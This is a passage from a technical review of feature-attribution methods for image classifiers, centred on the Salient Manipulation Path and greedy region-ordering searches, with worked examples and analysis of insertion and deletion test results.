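2. For each feature j that hasn't reached its end value xⱼᴱ, compute αⱼ = (∂f/∂xⱼ) · (xⱼᴱ − xⱼ), which estimates how much the output would change if that feature switched.
3. Move the s features with the largest αⱼ to their end values.
4. Credit each of them with its partial derivative times the distance it moved.

Zhang and colleagues write out only the insertion rule. The natural counterpart for deletion is to first remove the features that seem to lower the output most when removed.

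The function used earlier for Greedy PIG, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.4x₃, also works as an example here, with a zero baseline, the input (1, 1, 1) and s = 1. The first two features are redundant. At the baseline, the values of α are 1, 1 and 0.4, so x₁ and x₂ tie. If x₁ goes first, it gets 1, and the remaining values are 0 for x₂ and 0.4 for x₃. x₃ therefore goes next and gets 0.4, and x₂ goes last and gets 0. The scores (1, 0, 0.4) add up to 1.4, as completeness requires, and no other order gives scores with a larger variance. Greedy PIG selects the same two features, but its scores add up to less than 1.4.

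Ranking by gradient times distance, unlike ranking by gradient alone, doesn't depend on the features' units, because doubling a unit doubles the partial derivative and halves the distance. This makes the new rule easier to defend for tabular data than the guided path or the steepest-descent paths. But it loses additivity, as other model-dependent paths do.

Axiotis and colleagues describe almost the same search under the name Sequential Gradient. It is a version of Greedy PIG that needs less computation because it replaces each round's integral with a single gradient, and they found it competitive with the full method. Their goal, however, is for the first k features to keep the output as high as possible for every k, which amounts to maximising the insertion area.

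For that goal, greedy search has some theoretical support. A function is submodular if a feature adds less when more features are already present. If the output is at least roughly submodular, a greedy choice of k features comes within a constant factor of the best output that k features can reach. Axiotis and colleagues consider it an open question which conditions of this kind are realistic. Even where they hold, the guarantee applies to the output and doesn't show that the scores have a large variance.

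### What "factorial to linear" means

Zhang and colleagues claim that their method reduces the amount of computation from factorial to linear in d. With s = 1, the search takes d steps and needs one gradient per step, whereas an exhaustive search would compare d! orders. The search needs less computation because it follows one order without going back, and because one backward pass estimates α for every remaining feature. Measuring the actual jumps instead would take a forward pass per remaining feature at each step, or about 1.26 billion passes for a photograph of 50,176 pixels.

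Exhaustive search finds the order with the largest variance, while the greedy search finds an order that may or may not be close to it. Zhang and colleagues call their path near-optimal, but they give no bound on the gap and list the missing analysis among the paper's limitations. In the slides, they say more plainly that the algorithm can't guarantee a global optimum.

An exact search can work through subsets of features instead of every possible order. With s = 1, a feature's jump depends only on which features have already switched, not on their order, so we can find the best path by recording, for each subset, the largest sum of squared jumps on any path to it. Ten features have 1,024 subsets but 3,628,800 orders, and 20 features have about a million subsets. Single pixels would give far too many subsets, but someone who groups an image into 10 or 20 regions could use this method to check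 how close the greedy search comes to the best path.

### Limiting the step size

The credit in step 4 is a gradient times a movement, which equals the true change in output only when the movement is very small. Switching one pixel from black to its full brightness is not a small movement, and neither is switching 3,584 pixels together.

In the running example, suppose x₂ moves first. The gradient at the baseline (0, 0) is (0, 0), so x₂ gets 0 credit for moving from 0 to 2. At (0, 2), the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 2·0·2 = 0, so x₁ also gets 0 credit for moving from 0 to 1. The total credit is 0, although the output has risen to 2. If x₁ instead moves in ten steps of 0.1, its partial derivative takes the values 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6, and the total credit is 1.8. With a hundred steps, the total is 1.98.

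Zhang and colleagues add a limit, η, on the length of a step, which they call the infinitesimal constraint. The length is the sum of the distances the features move. If a step would be longer than η, the algorithm shrinks it in proportion, and the unfinished features stay among the candidates for the next step. The total distance from start to end is fixed, so the search still finishes. By default, η is 10% of that distance. At most ten steps can reach the limit and at most 14 can finish a full group, so the search takes no more than 24 steps in each direction on ImageNet.

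A step that covers a tenth of the distance from a baseline to a photograph is still long, so this setting reduces the completeness error but doesn't remove it. When features switch one at a time, the algorithm could avoid the error by crediting each feature with the measured change in output.

The limit can also produce a path that conflicts with the principle. Because a feature can stop partway, the path may fall outside the set of manipulation paths. In the running example with s = 1 and very small steps, suppose x₁ is chosen to break the tie at the baseline. After x₁ has moved slightly, x₂ has the larger α, and after x₂ has moved, x₁ catches up, so the two features advance in turn. As the steps shrink, the path approaches the curve x₂ = 2x₁/(2 − x₁), and the scores approach 1.09 and 0.91. These are more even than the straight line's 1.33 and 0.67, and far from the most concentrated scores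 of 2 and 0. If x₂ is chosen to break the tie instead, it keeps being chosen until it reaches 2, and x₁ then gets all the credit.

Completeness and concentration can therefore conflict. Very small steps make the scores add up correctly, but they also let the search alternate between features, which divides the credit among them. One solution is to finish moving each chosen group of features before the search chooses another, while still computing the credit in small steps.

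### Adding momentum

The second addition addresses the risk that a greedy search settles on a poor order. Instead of the current gradient, the improved version (SAMP++) uses a running average g, which it updates at every step:

g ← λ·g + (1 − λ)·∇f(x)

λ is between 0 and 1. At its default of 0.5, each gradient counts half as much as the next one. Zhang and colleagues borrow the idea of momentum from gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, where it carries the search across flat regions and out of shallow dips. Most of the improved version's gain on the insertion and deletion tests comes from the momentum term.

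The analogy with gradient descent is imperfect because a feature that has switched never switches back. Momentum therefore can't undo a bad choice, whereas in gradient descent it can carry a parameter back to earlier values. Momentum can still smooth out erratic gradients, which makes the next choices depend less on the gradient at a single point.

The algorithm also uses the averaged gradient to compute the credit. The average lags behind the true gradient, which adds a completeness error. In the running example, with x₂ first and the move of x₁ cut into ten steps, the total credit falls from 1.8 to 1.48 when λ = 0.5, while the correct total is 2. Using the averaged gradient to choose the features and the current gradient to compute their credit would avoid this error without extra computation.

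### What the principle rewards

In the running example, the two one-at-a-time orders give scores of (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both have a variance of 1, the most that two non-negative scores with a sum of 2 can have, so even a perfect search by this criterion couldn't determine whether x₁ should get all the credit or none of it. Both partial derivatives are 0 at the baseline, so the gradient search's result depends on how the software breaks ties.

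Ties like this are common when features play similar roles. The principle also conflicts with the symmetry argument for the straight-line path. For f = x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the most concentrated scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the principle requires unequal credit for interchangeable features.

Scores can also jump when a small change in the input breaks a tie between features. For the redundant pair f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, the greedy scores are (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1).

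Negative scores cause a different problem. Squaring removes the sign, so large positive and negative scores both raise the variance even when they cancel in the total. The three-feature function from the discussion of the guided path, f = x₁ + 10x₁(x₂ − x₃), can produce such scores even though its output rises by only 1 from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

| Path | Credit to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Variance |
|---|---|---|
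| x₂, then x₁, then x₃ | 11, 0, −10 | 73.6 |
| x₁ first, then the others in either order | 1, 10, −10 | 66.9 |
| x₃, then x₁, then x₂ | −9, 10, 0 | 60.2 |
| Straight line | 1, 5, −5 | 16.9 |
| x₁ last, after the others in either order | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |

Of the sets of scores in the table, the concentration principle selects (11, 0, −10), whose absolute values sum to 21. Most people would call (1, 0, 0) the most concentrated, because one feature has all the credit. That set is the result of the guided path, but it has the smallest variance in the table, and its absolute values sum to only 1. The greedy search moves x₁ first, because only x₁ has a non-zero gradient at the baseline, and ends with (1, 10, −10).

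These large scores aren't necessarily wrong, since (1, 0, 0) doesn't show the real effects of x₂ and x₃. But a reader who sees a score of 11 for a change of 1 would hardly find the explanation clear, and clarity was the reason for the principle. The problem disappears if no score is negative, because the variance then grows as the credit gathers on fewer features. The scores in the paper's example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), are all positive, but pixel scores for a real classifier usually have both signs.

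### When the greedy search picks the less concentrated order

Starting the running example at (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 0) removes the tie. The output rises from 0.25 to 2, so the features share a total of 1.75. At the start, α is 1·0.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0.25·1 = 0.25 for x₂, so the search moves x₁ first. With exact integration, the results are as follows:

| Path from (0.5, 1) to (1, 2) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Variance |
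|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, the greedy choice | 0.75 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Straight line | 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.085 |
| x₂ first | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.391 |

The search picks the worse of the two orders, and its scores are less concentrated than even those of the straight line. This happens because x₁ and x₂ reinforce each other. When x₁ moves first, x₂ is still small. When x₂ moves afterwards, its score includes the benefit of the larger x₁.

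With two features, we can work out exactly when this happens. Let p be the change in output from switching only feature 1, and q the change from switching only feature 2, with p > q. Let I = C − p − q be their interaction, the part of the total change C that requires switching both.

- If feature 1 goes first, the scores are p and C − p, and the gap between them is p − q − I.
- If feature 2 goes first, the scores are C − q and q, and the gap is p − q + I.

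The variance is a quarter of the squared gap. Moving the stronger feature first therefore gives the larger variance only if I is negative, meaning that the features overlap. It gives the smaller variance if I is positive, as in the example, where p = 0.75, q = 0.25 and I = 0.75.

Photographs probably contain both kinds of interaction. Two patches of fur may be redundant evidence for a dog, while an eye and a nose may count for more together than apart. The greedy rule suits redundant evidence, where theory also supports greedy selection.

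Inserting x₁ before x₂ takes the output from 0.25 to 1 and then 2, while the other order takes it from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 2. The greedy search therefore finds the order with the larger insertion area. But the insertion test inserts features in order of their scores, and the greedy scores (0.75, 1) put x₂ first, so the test uses the order with the smaller area.

Searching in the deletion direction can correct the mistake. At the input (1, 2), the estimated drops are 4·0.5 = 2 for x₁ and 1·1 = 1 for x₂, so the search removes x₁ first. The output falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The resulting scores, 1.5 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, are the most concentrated available.

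Zhang and colleagues run the search in both directions and add the two sets of scores, as a compromise between the insertion and deletion tests. Adding them works against their own principle of seeking concentrated scores. With two features, one shared baseline and exact jumps, insertion and deletion always find opposite orders, because the feature that adds more on its own is also the one whose removal lowers the output more. The sum of their scores is then twice the Shapley value. In this example, the sum is (2.25, 1.25), and half of it has a variance of 0.063, compared with 0.391 for deletion alone.

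With many features, the two runs cover only two of the possible orders, so their sum needn't match the Shapley value. In the experiments, the two directions also use different baselines, a blurred image for insertion and a black one for deletion. Averaging paths never gives a higher variance than the best single path, so following the principle strictly would mean using one baseline, computing both directions and keeping the more concentrated result.

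### The authors' reply

Zhang and colleagues argue that pursuing variance does not distort the scores, because their method is a path method and so satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. They say these axioms prevent it from pursuing variance blindly, so it ignores only ambiguous features and never essential ones. In their example, a model counts blue pixels, and their scores agree with the count.

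The axioms provide some protection, but every row of the three-feature table above satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom, including the row with scores of 11 and −10.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) explicitly separates choosing a path from assigning credit along it. It proves that for any given smooth path, a set of axioms leaves only one way to assign credit, the usual path integral. According to the paper, those axioms can't justify a criterion for choosing the path.

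The counting model doesn't test the criterion either. Each pixel adds 1 to the count if it's blue and 0 otherwise, regardless of the other pixels. If each pixel switches as a whole, the model is additive and every path gives the same scores.

The choice matters if the model is changed slightly, so that it outputs 1 if the image contains at least one blue pixel and 0 otherwise. With exact jumps and a baseline without blue, the first blue pixel to switch gets a score of 1 and all the others get 0. These scores satisfy completeness and the dummy axiom, and they have the largest possible variance for non-negative scores. They correctly show that one blue pixel is enough, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know which pixels the model could have relied on, because any other blue pixel would have had the same effect.

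## 2024: What the first tests of the concentrated path showed

Zhang and colleagues tested the Salient Manipulation Path on 100 random images each from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used an existing ResNet-50 network for ImageNet and trained a small five-layer network for each of the other two. Their main measures were the insertion test, which started from a blurred image, and the deletion test, which replaced pixels with black. They reimplemented all the competing methods and fixed some bugs in the public code, because published results for the same method differ widely between papers.

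### Areas above 1

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then a final step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used the raw score because the probability of one class also depends on the other classes' scores. They divided each score on the curve by the intact image's score and averaged the results. Raw scores have no upper limit and can be negative, so an insertion area can exceed 1 and a deletion area can fall below 0.

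The improved version of the method has an insertion area of 1.116 on ImageNet, which means that the partly restored photographs scored, on average, 11.6% higher than the complete ones. This could be because they leave out background that lowers the class score. Zhang and colleagues show one path on which the output rises quickly and then drops slightly at the end, and they attribute the drop to background pixels. But the insertion area would be just as high if the chosen pixels formed a pattern that raised the score without showing more of the object.

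Raw scores also have no natural zero, so the size of a gap is hard to interpret. Suppose an intact image scores 10 and the scores along the deletion curve average 2, for an area of 2/10 = 0.2. Adding 10 to the raw score of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the area to 12/20 = 0.6.

The way researchers run the test can even change which method scores higher. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with the two tests, hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the image. When Petsiuk and colleagues measured probabilities on ResNet-50, RISE had a larger insertion area (0.727) than LIME (0.694) or Grad-CAM (0.677). In the 2024 experiments, RISE had a smaller area (0.849) than LIME (0.898) or Grad-CAM (0.897).

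### The main results

The table gives the results for the path methods and three others. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

| Method | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, insertion | CIFAR-10, deletion | CIFAR-10, insertion | MNIST, deletion | MNIST, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.197 | 0.725 | −0.372 | 1.452 | −0.038 | 0.795 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.712 | −0.107 | 1.407 | 0.021 | 0.804 |
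| Guided | 0.167 | 0.699 | −0.276 | 1.209 | −0.041 | 0.762 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.897 | 0.314 | 0.863 | 0.221 | 0.715 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.898 | 0.479 | 0.722 | 0.282 | 0.597 |
| RISE | 0.282 | 0.849 | 0.149 | 0.904 | 0.059 | 0.651 |
| Salient Manipulation Path | 0.154 | 0.984 | −0.733 | 1.458 | −0.093 | 1.074 |
| Improved version | 0.145 | 1.116 | −0.899 | 1.514 | −0.137 | 1.050 |

The new method has the best average in every column, but some of the leads are small for a sample of 100 images. On ImageNet, deletion areas vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the methods had been run on separate samples, the improved version's lead of 0.022 over the guided path would have a standard error of about 0.018. Comparing the methods image by image could give a more precise estimate of the lead. The insertion lead on ImageNet is much too large to be due to chance, but the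 lead over the straight line on CIFAR-10 insertion could easily be due to chance.

These figures compare complete methods that differ in their paths, baselines and the number of runs they combine, so even a clear win doesn't show that greater concentration caused it. None of the figures measures the variance of the scores, which the concentration principle maximises. A direct test would compute many paths between the same two images and check whether paths whose scores vary more also do better on the tests.

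### Each direction wins its own test

Zhang and colleagues also tested each search direction alone on ImageNet:

| Search direction | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| Insertion only | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| Both | 0.159 | 1.056 |

The figures for both directions match those for the version with the step limit but no momentum, so these runs probably left momentum out.

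Searching by deletion gives by far the best deletion area but a lower insertion area than the straight, blur and guided paths. Searching by insertion gives by far the best insertion area but a deletion area no better than the straight line's. If either search had found a generally better pixel ranking, it should have had some advantage on the other test too. The full method adds the two sets of scores and does fairly well on both tests.

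### Momentum and the step limit

The improved version adds momentum and a step limit. On ImageNet, momentum alone raises the insertion area from 0.984 to 1.088 and lowers the deletion area from 0.154 to 0.144. The step limit alone raises the insertion area to 1.056 but slightly worsens the deletion area, to 0.159. The best momentum setting on ImageNet was about 0.3, but Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 on all three collections, so they didn't tune it for the best ImageNet result.

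They say that the step limit has no significant effect on the two tests, but their own figures show a large one. The limit here is a fraction of the total distance from start to end:

| Step limit | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (default) | 0.159 | 1.056 |
| 1/50 | 0.218 | 1.130 |
| 1/100 | 0.249 | 1.031 |
| 1/200 | 0.279 | 0.939 |

At the 1/50 limit, the deletion area is already worse than the straight line's 0.197. This may be because short steps let the search alternate between pixels, which spreads the credit among them. Zhang and colleagues used the 1/50 limit for their visual comparisons because it shows finer detail, and the 1/10 limit for the main results, so the sharpest heat maps and the best test scores come from different settings.

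Zhang and colleagues checked whether the limit makes the scores add up correctly by calculating the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in output. The correlation rose as they tightened the limit, until numerical errors dominated in one of the experiments. This supports the reasoning behind the limit, but correlation is a weak test of completeness because it would still be perfect if every sum were half of what it should be. They also ran the check only on their own method, so it can't show an advantage over other paths.

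The deletion area gets steadily worse as the steps get shorter, so choosing the limit by its deletion score favors longer steps, which make the attribution scores add up less accurately.

### Using the test's own baselines

The default search starts its insertion run from a blurred image and ends its deletion run at a black one, exactly as the tests do. Zhang and colleagues tried other images for the insertion run, with a step limit of 1/50:

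| Deletion baseline | Insertion baseline | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Blurred | 0.218 | 1.130 |
| Black | Black | 0.254 | 0.779 |
| Black | White | 0.272 | 0.743 |
| Black | Uniform random noise | 0.257 | 0.681 |

With a black baseline for both directions, the insertion area falls from 1.130 to 0.779, which is still above the straight line's 0.725 but below Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE. The deletion area is 0.254, worse than for the straight line and the guided path. Momentum might recover part of the loss, but much of the lead on insertion depends on matching the baseline to the test.

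Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline barely changes the outlines in the heat maps but significantly affects the measured areas, and that the results are best when the baselines match those of the test. A fairer comparison would give other path methods the same help. For Integrated Gradients, that would mean running it once from the black image and once from the blurred one, then adding the scores.

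### A search aimed at the test

The method's search and the test used to judge it are almost the same procedure. The insertion search starts from a blurred image and repeatedly adds the 3,584 pixels that it estimates will raise the output most. The insertion test also starts from a blurred image, adds 1,792 pixels at a time, and gives a better result when the output rises early. Pixels that the search adds early tend to coincide with large rises in output, so they get high scores, and the test then adds them early too. The deletion search resembles the deletion test in the same way.

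This makes the main results partly circular. They show that the search can find an order in which the output rises or falls quickly, which is useful for someone who wants a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the prediction. The results are much weaker evidence that the scores describe how the model processes an ordinary photograph, or that this path divides the credit better than another.

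But circularity doesn't necessarily make the explanations bad. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone who trusts such a test wouldn't search for the ranking that does best on it. They did this for a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their search ranks the words from the top down, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each stage. It optimizes a score that combines a deletion measure with an insertion measure, and it reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.481 for Integrated Gradients.

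A measure can stop being informative once people optimise it directly, which is known as Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this in their rankings and found little. The rankings also did well on average on several other measures, were competitive on tests with known correct answers, and showed no strong evidence of exploiting quirks of the model.

But their sentences had 19 words on average, while an ImageNet photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a search over single pixels has far more chances to find a pattern that fools the network. Petsiuk and colleagues warned in 2018 that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, in which tiny changes greatly alter the model's confidence. This is one reason RISE builds its masks from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. The Salient Manipulation Path can choose any scattered set of pixels, so it lacks this protection.

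The tests also have problems that don't depend on the search. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared over 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the values used to replace features. They also prove that, for a linear model, Integrated Gradients and RISE are among the best methods if the test replaces features with zeros, but the plain gradient is best if it adds uniform noise.

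The insertion ranking was more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data. Picard and colleagues argue that the test therefore favours methods that get from these images to more familiar ones in as few steps as possible. The new method's clearest lead on ImageNet is on insertion, so much of that lead may come from how ResNet-50 reacts to unfamiliar, half-blurred images.

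### Evidence from other tests

Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests that resemble the search less closely. The first, μFidelity, removes random groups of pixels and measures the correlation between the groups' total scores and the resulting drops in output. Because the groups are random, a method can't do well just by finding one good order, and the test uses the size of the scores as well as their ranking. On MNIST, the improved version scored 0.461, the straight line and the guided path both scored 0.453, the blur path 0.292 and RISE 0.286. A lead of 0.008 on small images of digits suggests that the new scores are about as faithful as the straight line's.

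The second is the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Zhang and colleagues used the test images from PASCAL VOC2007, a collection of photographs with labelled objects.

| Method | Accuracy in the pointing game |
|---|---|
| RISE | 87.33% |
| Improved Salient Manipulation Path | 80.75% |
| Straight line | 76.31% |
| Blur | 76.19% |
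| Guided | 72.82% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the new path has an advantage over other paths, because the search doesn't use the boxes. The new path beat the straight line by 4.4 percentage points, a much smaller gap than on ImageNet insertion. RISE, which follows no path, did better still. Zhang and colleagues explain that RISE works with blocks of pixels, so one stray pixel can't decide its result, as it can for a method that scores every pixel separately. The figure for RISE is identical to the one Petsiuk and colleagues published for the network VGG16 in 2018, so it probably comes from that paper. The same comparison includes an older contrastive method that scored 80.00%, about level with the new path.

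Zhang and colleagues prefer the insertion and deletion tests because nobody can guarantee that a model uses the same features as a person. Petsiuk and colleagues had made the same argument with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road to recognise the car, a correct explanation should highlight the road, but the pointing game would count this as a miss. Zhang and colleagues concede that the insertion and deletion tests may leak information. Since both kinds of test have known flaws, a method that did clearly better on both would have a stronger case. On the pointing game, the new path beats the other paths but not RISE.

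Some further examples are only visual. On images made of several digits, the heat map for the class "0" marks only the zero. For a network trained to distinguish 200 bird species, the heat map for the correct species is stronger than those for other species, but the others don't disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores gather on the object when the network is confident and spread into the background when it is not, so how concentrated they are depends on the model's confidence as well as the path.

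### Running time on MNIST

On MNIST, the improved version took 0.235 seconds, the straight line 0.207 and the guided path 0.344. Estimating Shapley values by sampling took 14.390 seconds, about 61 times as long as the improved version, and a faster approximation called Deep SHAP took 0.748 seconds. The improved version also had better insertion and deletion areas than both Shapley methods. This is unsurprising, since ranking by Shapley value does not necessarily maximise the insertion area.

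These times don't apply directly to photographs. A digit has 784 pixels, and the search switches 10 at a time, so it needs at least 79 steps in each direction. On ImageNet, it needs at most 24 at the default settings, but each gradient takes much longer to compute in ResNet-50 than in a five-layer network. The two searches together use at most 48 gradient evaluations per photograph, or at most 128 with the 1/50 limit. Both figures are within the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient for the straight line. But the steps in each direction can't run in parallel, unlike those of the straight line, so the search can take longer even with the same number of gradients.

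## 2024 to 2026: Ordering image regions by querying the model, and what the search costs

The Salient Manipulation Path chooses its next pixels by a gradient, which only estimates what switching them would do. Measuring every possible switch in a photograph would take over a billion model calls, but it becomes affordable if we divide the image into about 50 regions. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, build an order this way, developing a method they first presented in 2024:

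1. Divide the image into regions. The default is 49 superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. For each region not yet chosen, show the model that region together with the chosen ones, mask everything else, and compute an objective.
3. Keep the region that gives the highest value.
4. Repeat until every region has a place in the order.

The resulting path switches one region at a time. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on models that only return outputs. On ImageBind, which links images, text and sound, regions from the segmentation tool Segment Anything gave a much worse deletion area than superpixels (0.221 against 0.128). Chen and colleagues say this is because some of those regions are too large and mix helpful and harmful parts of the image.

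### What the search maximises

Let V be the set of all regions and S the chosen ones. G(S) is the similarity between the model's internal description of an image that shows only S and its description of the target class. Chen and colleagues maximise

F(S) = 20·G(S) + 5·(1 − G(V∖S)) + 0.05·confidence + 0.01·variety

The first term rewards regions that are enough on their own for the model to predict the class. The second rewards regions whose removal destroys that prediction, since V∖S is the image without S. Confidence is high when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few classes, and variety is high when the chosen regions differ from each other. Leaving out either confidence or variety changes the insertion area by less than 0.003, so the result depends almost entirely on the first two terms.

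The balance between the first two terms can change the order. Suppose each feature in the earlier function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.4x₃ is a region, and f serves as G. Regions 1 and 2 are redundant and tie for first place, so we can put region 1 first. With weights of 20 and 5, region 3 goes next. With equal weights, region 2 goes next, because the output falls sharply only when both redundant regions are removed. The order 1, 2, 3 has a worse insertion area than 1, 3, 2 (0.90 against 1.03) but a better deletion area (0.83 against 1.03).

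Equal weights also cancel every interaction between two regions. Suppose an effect of 1 appears only when the input includes both regions i and j. Then G(S) − G(V∖S) is −1 if S contains neither region, 0 if it contains one and 1 if it contains both, so adding either region raises the difference by 1, regardless of order. So greedy search with equal weights ranks the regions by Shapley value if the model has no interactions among three or more regions.

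### Diminishing gains and what they guarantee

With a submodular objective, as noted earlier, gains diminish as regions are added. Formally, for any sets S ⊆ T and any region i outside T,

F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T)

If the objective also starts at 0 and never falls as regions are added, the first k regions chosen by a greedy search achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value that any k regions can reach.

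This theorem compares one set with the best set of the same size. An order adds regions one at a time, so each set contains the one before, but the best sets of different sizes need not be nested in this way. Suppose region A alone gives an output of 0.6, while B and C give 0.5 each. A overlaps with both B and C, so A with either one gives 0.8, but B and C together give 1.0, as do all three. This function is submodular, yet the best pair, B and C, does not contain the best single region, A.

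| Order | Outputs as regions are added | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (greedy) | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.633 |
| B, C, A | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.667 |

The greedy pair reaches 80% of the best pair's output, well above the guaranteed 63%, but the greedy order isn't the best one. No order can have the best single region first and also have the best pair as its first two regions.

We can still apply the bound at every size and add up the results to bound the insertion area. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of this kind under further assumptions. The simple version works only if the objective is the quantity that the insertion curve plots, and even then it is weak. An insertion area measured in probabilities can't exceed 1, so the guaranteed area is never more than 0.632. RISE, which does no search, reached 0.636 in the *PhaseWin* experiments on CLIP ViT-L/14,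 a network that matches images with text.

The objectives in use aren't submodular, because two regions can contribute more together than the sum of what each contributes alone. Adding a distracting region can also lower the output. Chen and colleagues presented their 2024 method as submodular subset selection, but their 2025 paper doesn't assume that gains diminish or that adding a region never lowers the objective.

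Gu and colleagues go further and show that the two-sided objective with equal weights can't be submodular unless it is additive. The reason is its symmetry. Adding region i to an empty image raises the objective by

[G({i}) − G(∅)] + [G(V) − G(V∖{i})]

Adding region i last raises the set's score by the same two amounts as adding it first, in the opposite order, so the total gain is the same. If gains can only shrink as the set grows, they must therefore be constant.

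### When greedy insertion is provably optimal

Some explanations insert concepts, such as "stripes" or "wheel", instead of image regions. They write the network's internal activity as a sum of concept patterns, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. If the rest of the network is linear, the class score has the form

f = b + c₁ + … + cₙ

where cᵢ is the fixed contribution of concept i. Greedy search then adds the concepts from the largest contribution to the smallest. For every t, the t largest contributions have the largest possible sum, so no other order gives a higher score at any point on the insertion curve.

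The result depends on these conditions:

- The concepts describe the last layer before the class scores, so no kinks or products come after them.
- The curve plots the raw class score, or something that always rises with it.
- Each concept can be switched on independently and counts as one step on the horizontal axis.

Concepts from an earlier layer usually violate the first condition. Probabilities over many classes can violate the second, because a concept that raises one class's score may raise another's even more. When all the conditions hold, the raw score is additive and every path gives concept i the same credit, cᵢ. The conditions that make greedy search optimal therefore also make the attributions independent of the path, and one measurement per concept is enough to find the order.

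### What 50 regions cost

Fifty regions can be ordered in 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) ways. The earlier shortcut of searching over subsets would still require measuring about 10¹⁵ subsets.

| Method | Model calls for 50 regions | What the saving gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search over subsets | About 10¹⁵ forward passes | Nothing |
| Exact greedy search | 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 forward passes | Any order that starts with a worse choice and ends better |
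| Shapley values from m random orders | About 50m forward passes | Precision, and the focus on one good order |
| Greedy search scored by gradients | 50 backward passes, each after a forward pass | Measured gains, which become estimates |

The figure of 1,275 assumes one forward pass per candidate. A two-sided objective requires two passes per candidate, one on the image with only the chosen regions and one on the image without them, for a total of 2,550.

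Evaluating about 25 random orders takes as many model calls as the one-pass greedy search. If a region's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, its average over 25 orders has a typical error of 0.04. More orders reduce this error but, as noted earlier, may not give the best insertion area. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs for random subsets of regions, had an insertion area of 0.471 on ImageBind after 1,000 calls. The search by Chen and colleagues reached 0.746 with 1,660 calls.

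Scoring regions by gradients saves far more model calls, but as with the Salient Manipulation Path, gradients can poorly predict the effect of a change as large as switching a whole region.

Greedy search can test all the candidates in a round as one batch, although the rounds must run in sequence. Batching shortens the wait on one's own hardware, but Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the number of calls a commercial provider charges for.

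### Searching from both ends

To save calls, Chen and colleagues fill the order from the front and the back together. In each round, they:

1. Score every remaining region as an addition to the front list and append the best one.
2. Take the 8 regions with the lowest scores from the same scan.
3. Test each of these 8 as an addition to the back list, and place the one that gives the lowest value just ahead of the regions already there.

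Each round places two regions, so the front scans for 49 regions need only 49 + 47 + … + 1 = 625 evaluations. The back list adds 180, for a total of 805, against 1,225 for ordinary greedy search. With both sides of the objective and some fixed overhead included, the search makes at most 1,660 model calls instead of 2,500. The number of calls still grows quadratically with the region count.

The saving has a clear price in insertion area. These are the results on ImageBind:

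| Search | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact greedy | 0.810 | 0.126 | 32 |
| Two-ended, pool of 1 | 0.645 | 0.205 | 16 |
| Two-ended, pool of 8 (default) | 0.746 | 0.128 | 20 |
| Two-ended, pool of 16 | 0.754 | 0.127 | 25 |

Doubling the pool from 8 to 16 recovers only 0.008 of the 0.064 lost on insertion. The main problem is probably that regions for the back list are tested in combination with other unimportant regions, whereas the insertion curve adds them after the important ones. A region that seems useless alone but completes an object can therefore be placed near the end of the order.

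The two-ended search still beat every other method compared on insertion, but the search closely resembles the insertion test, as with the Salient Manipulation Path. On μFidelity, which removes random groups of regions, its lead often disappears. With ResNet-101, it scored 0.420, behind the plain gradient at 0.456 and a method based on statistical dependence at 0.581.

### PhaseWin: measuring only the promising regions

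Most regions that score badly in one round of greedy search also score badly in the next, so measuring them all again wastes calls. PhaseWin, the method of Gu and colleagues, works in phases:

1. Measure the gain of every remaining region and accept the best. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Sort the others by comparing their gains with the reference. Regions above a high threshold become candidates, regions below a very low one are discarded, and those in between wait for the next phase.
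3. Put the candidates with the highest stored gains, usually 16, into a window. Measure only some of them again, accept or postpone each one, and refill the window from the remaining candidates.
4. When a newly measured gain falls too far below the reference, end the phase and scan all the waiting regions again.

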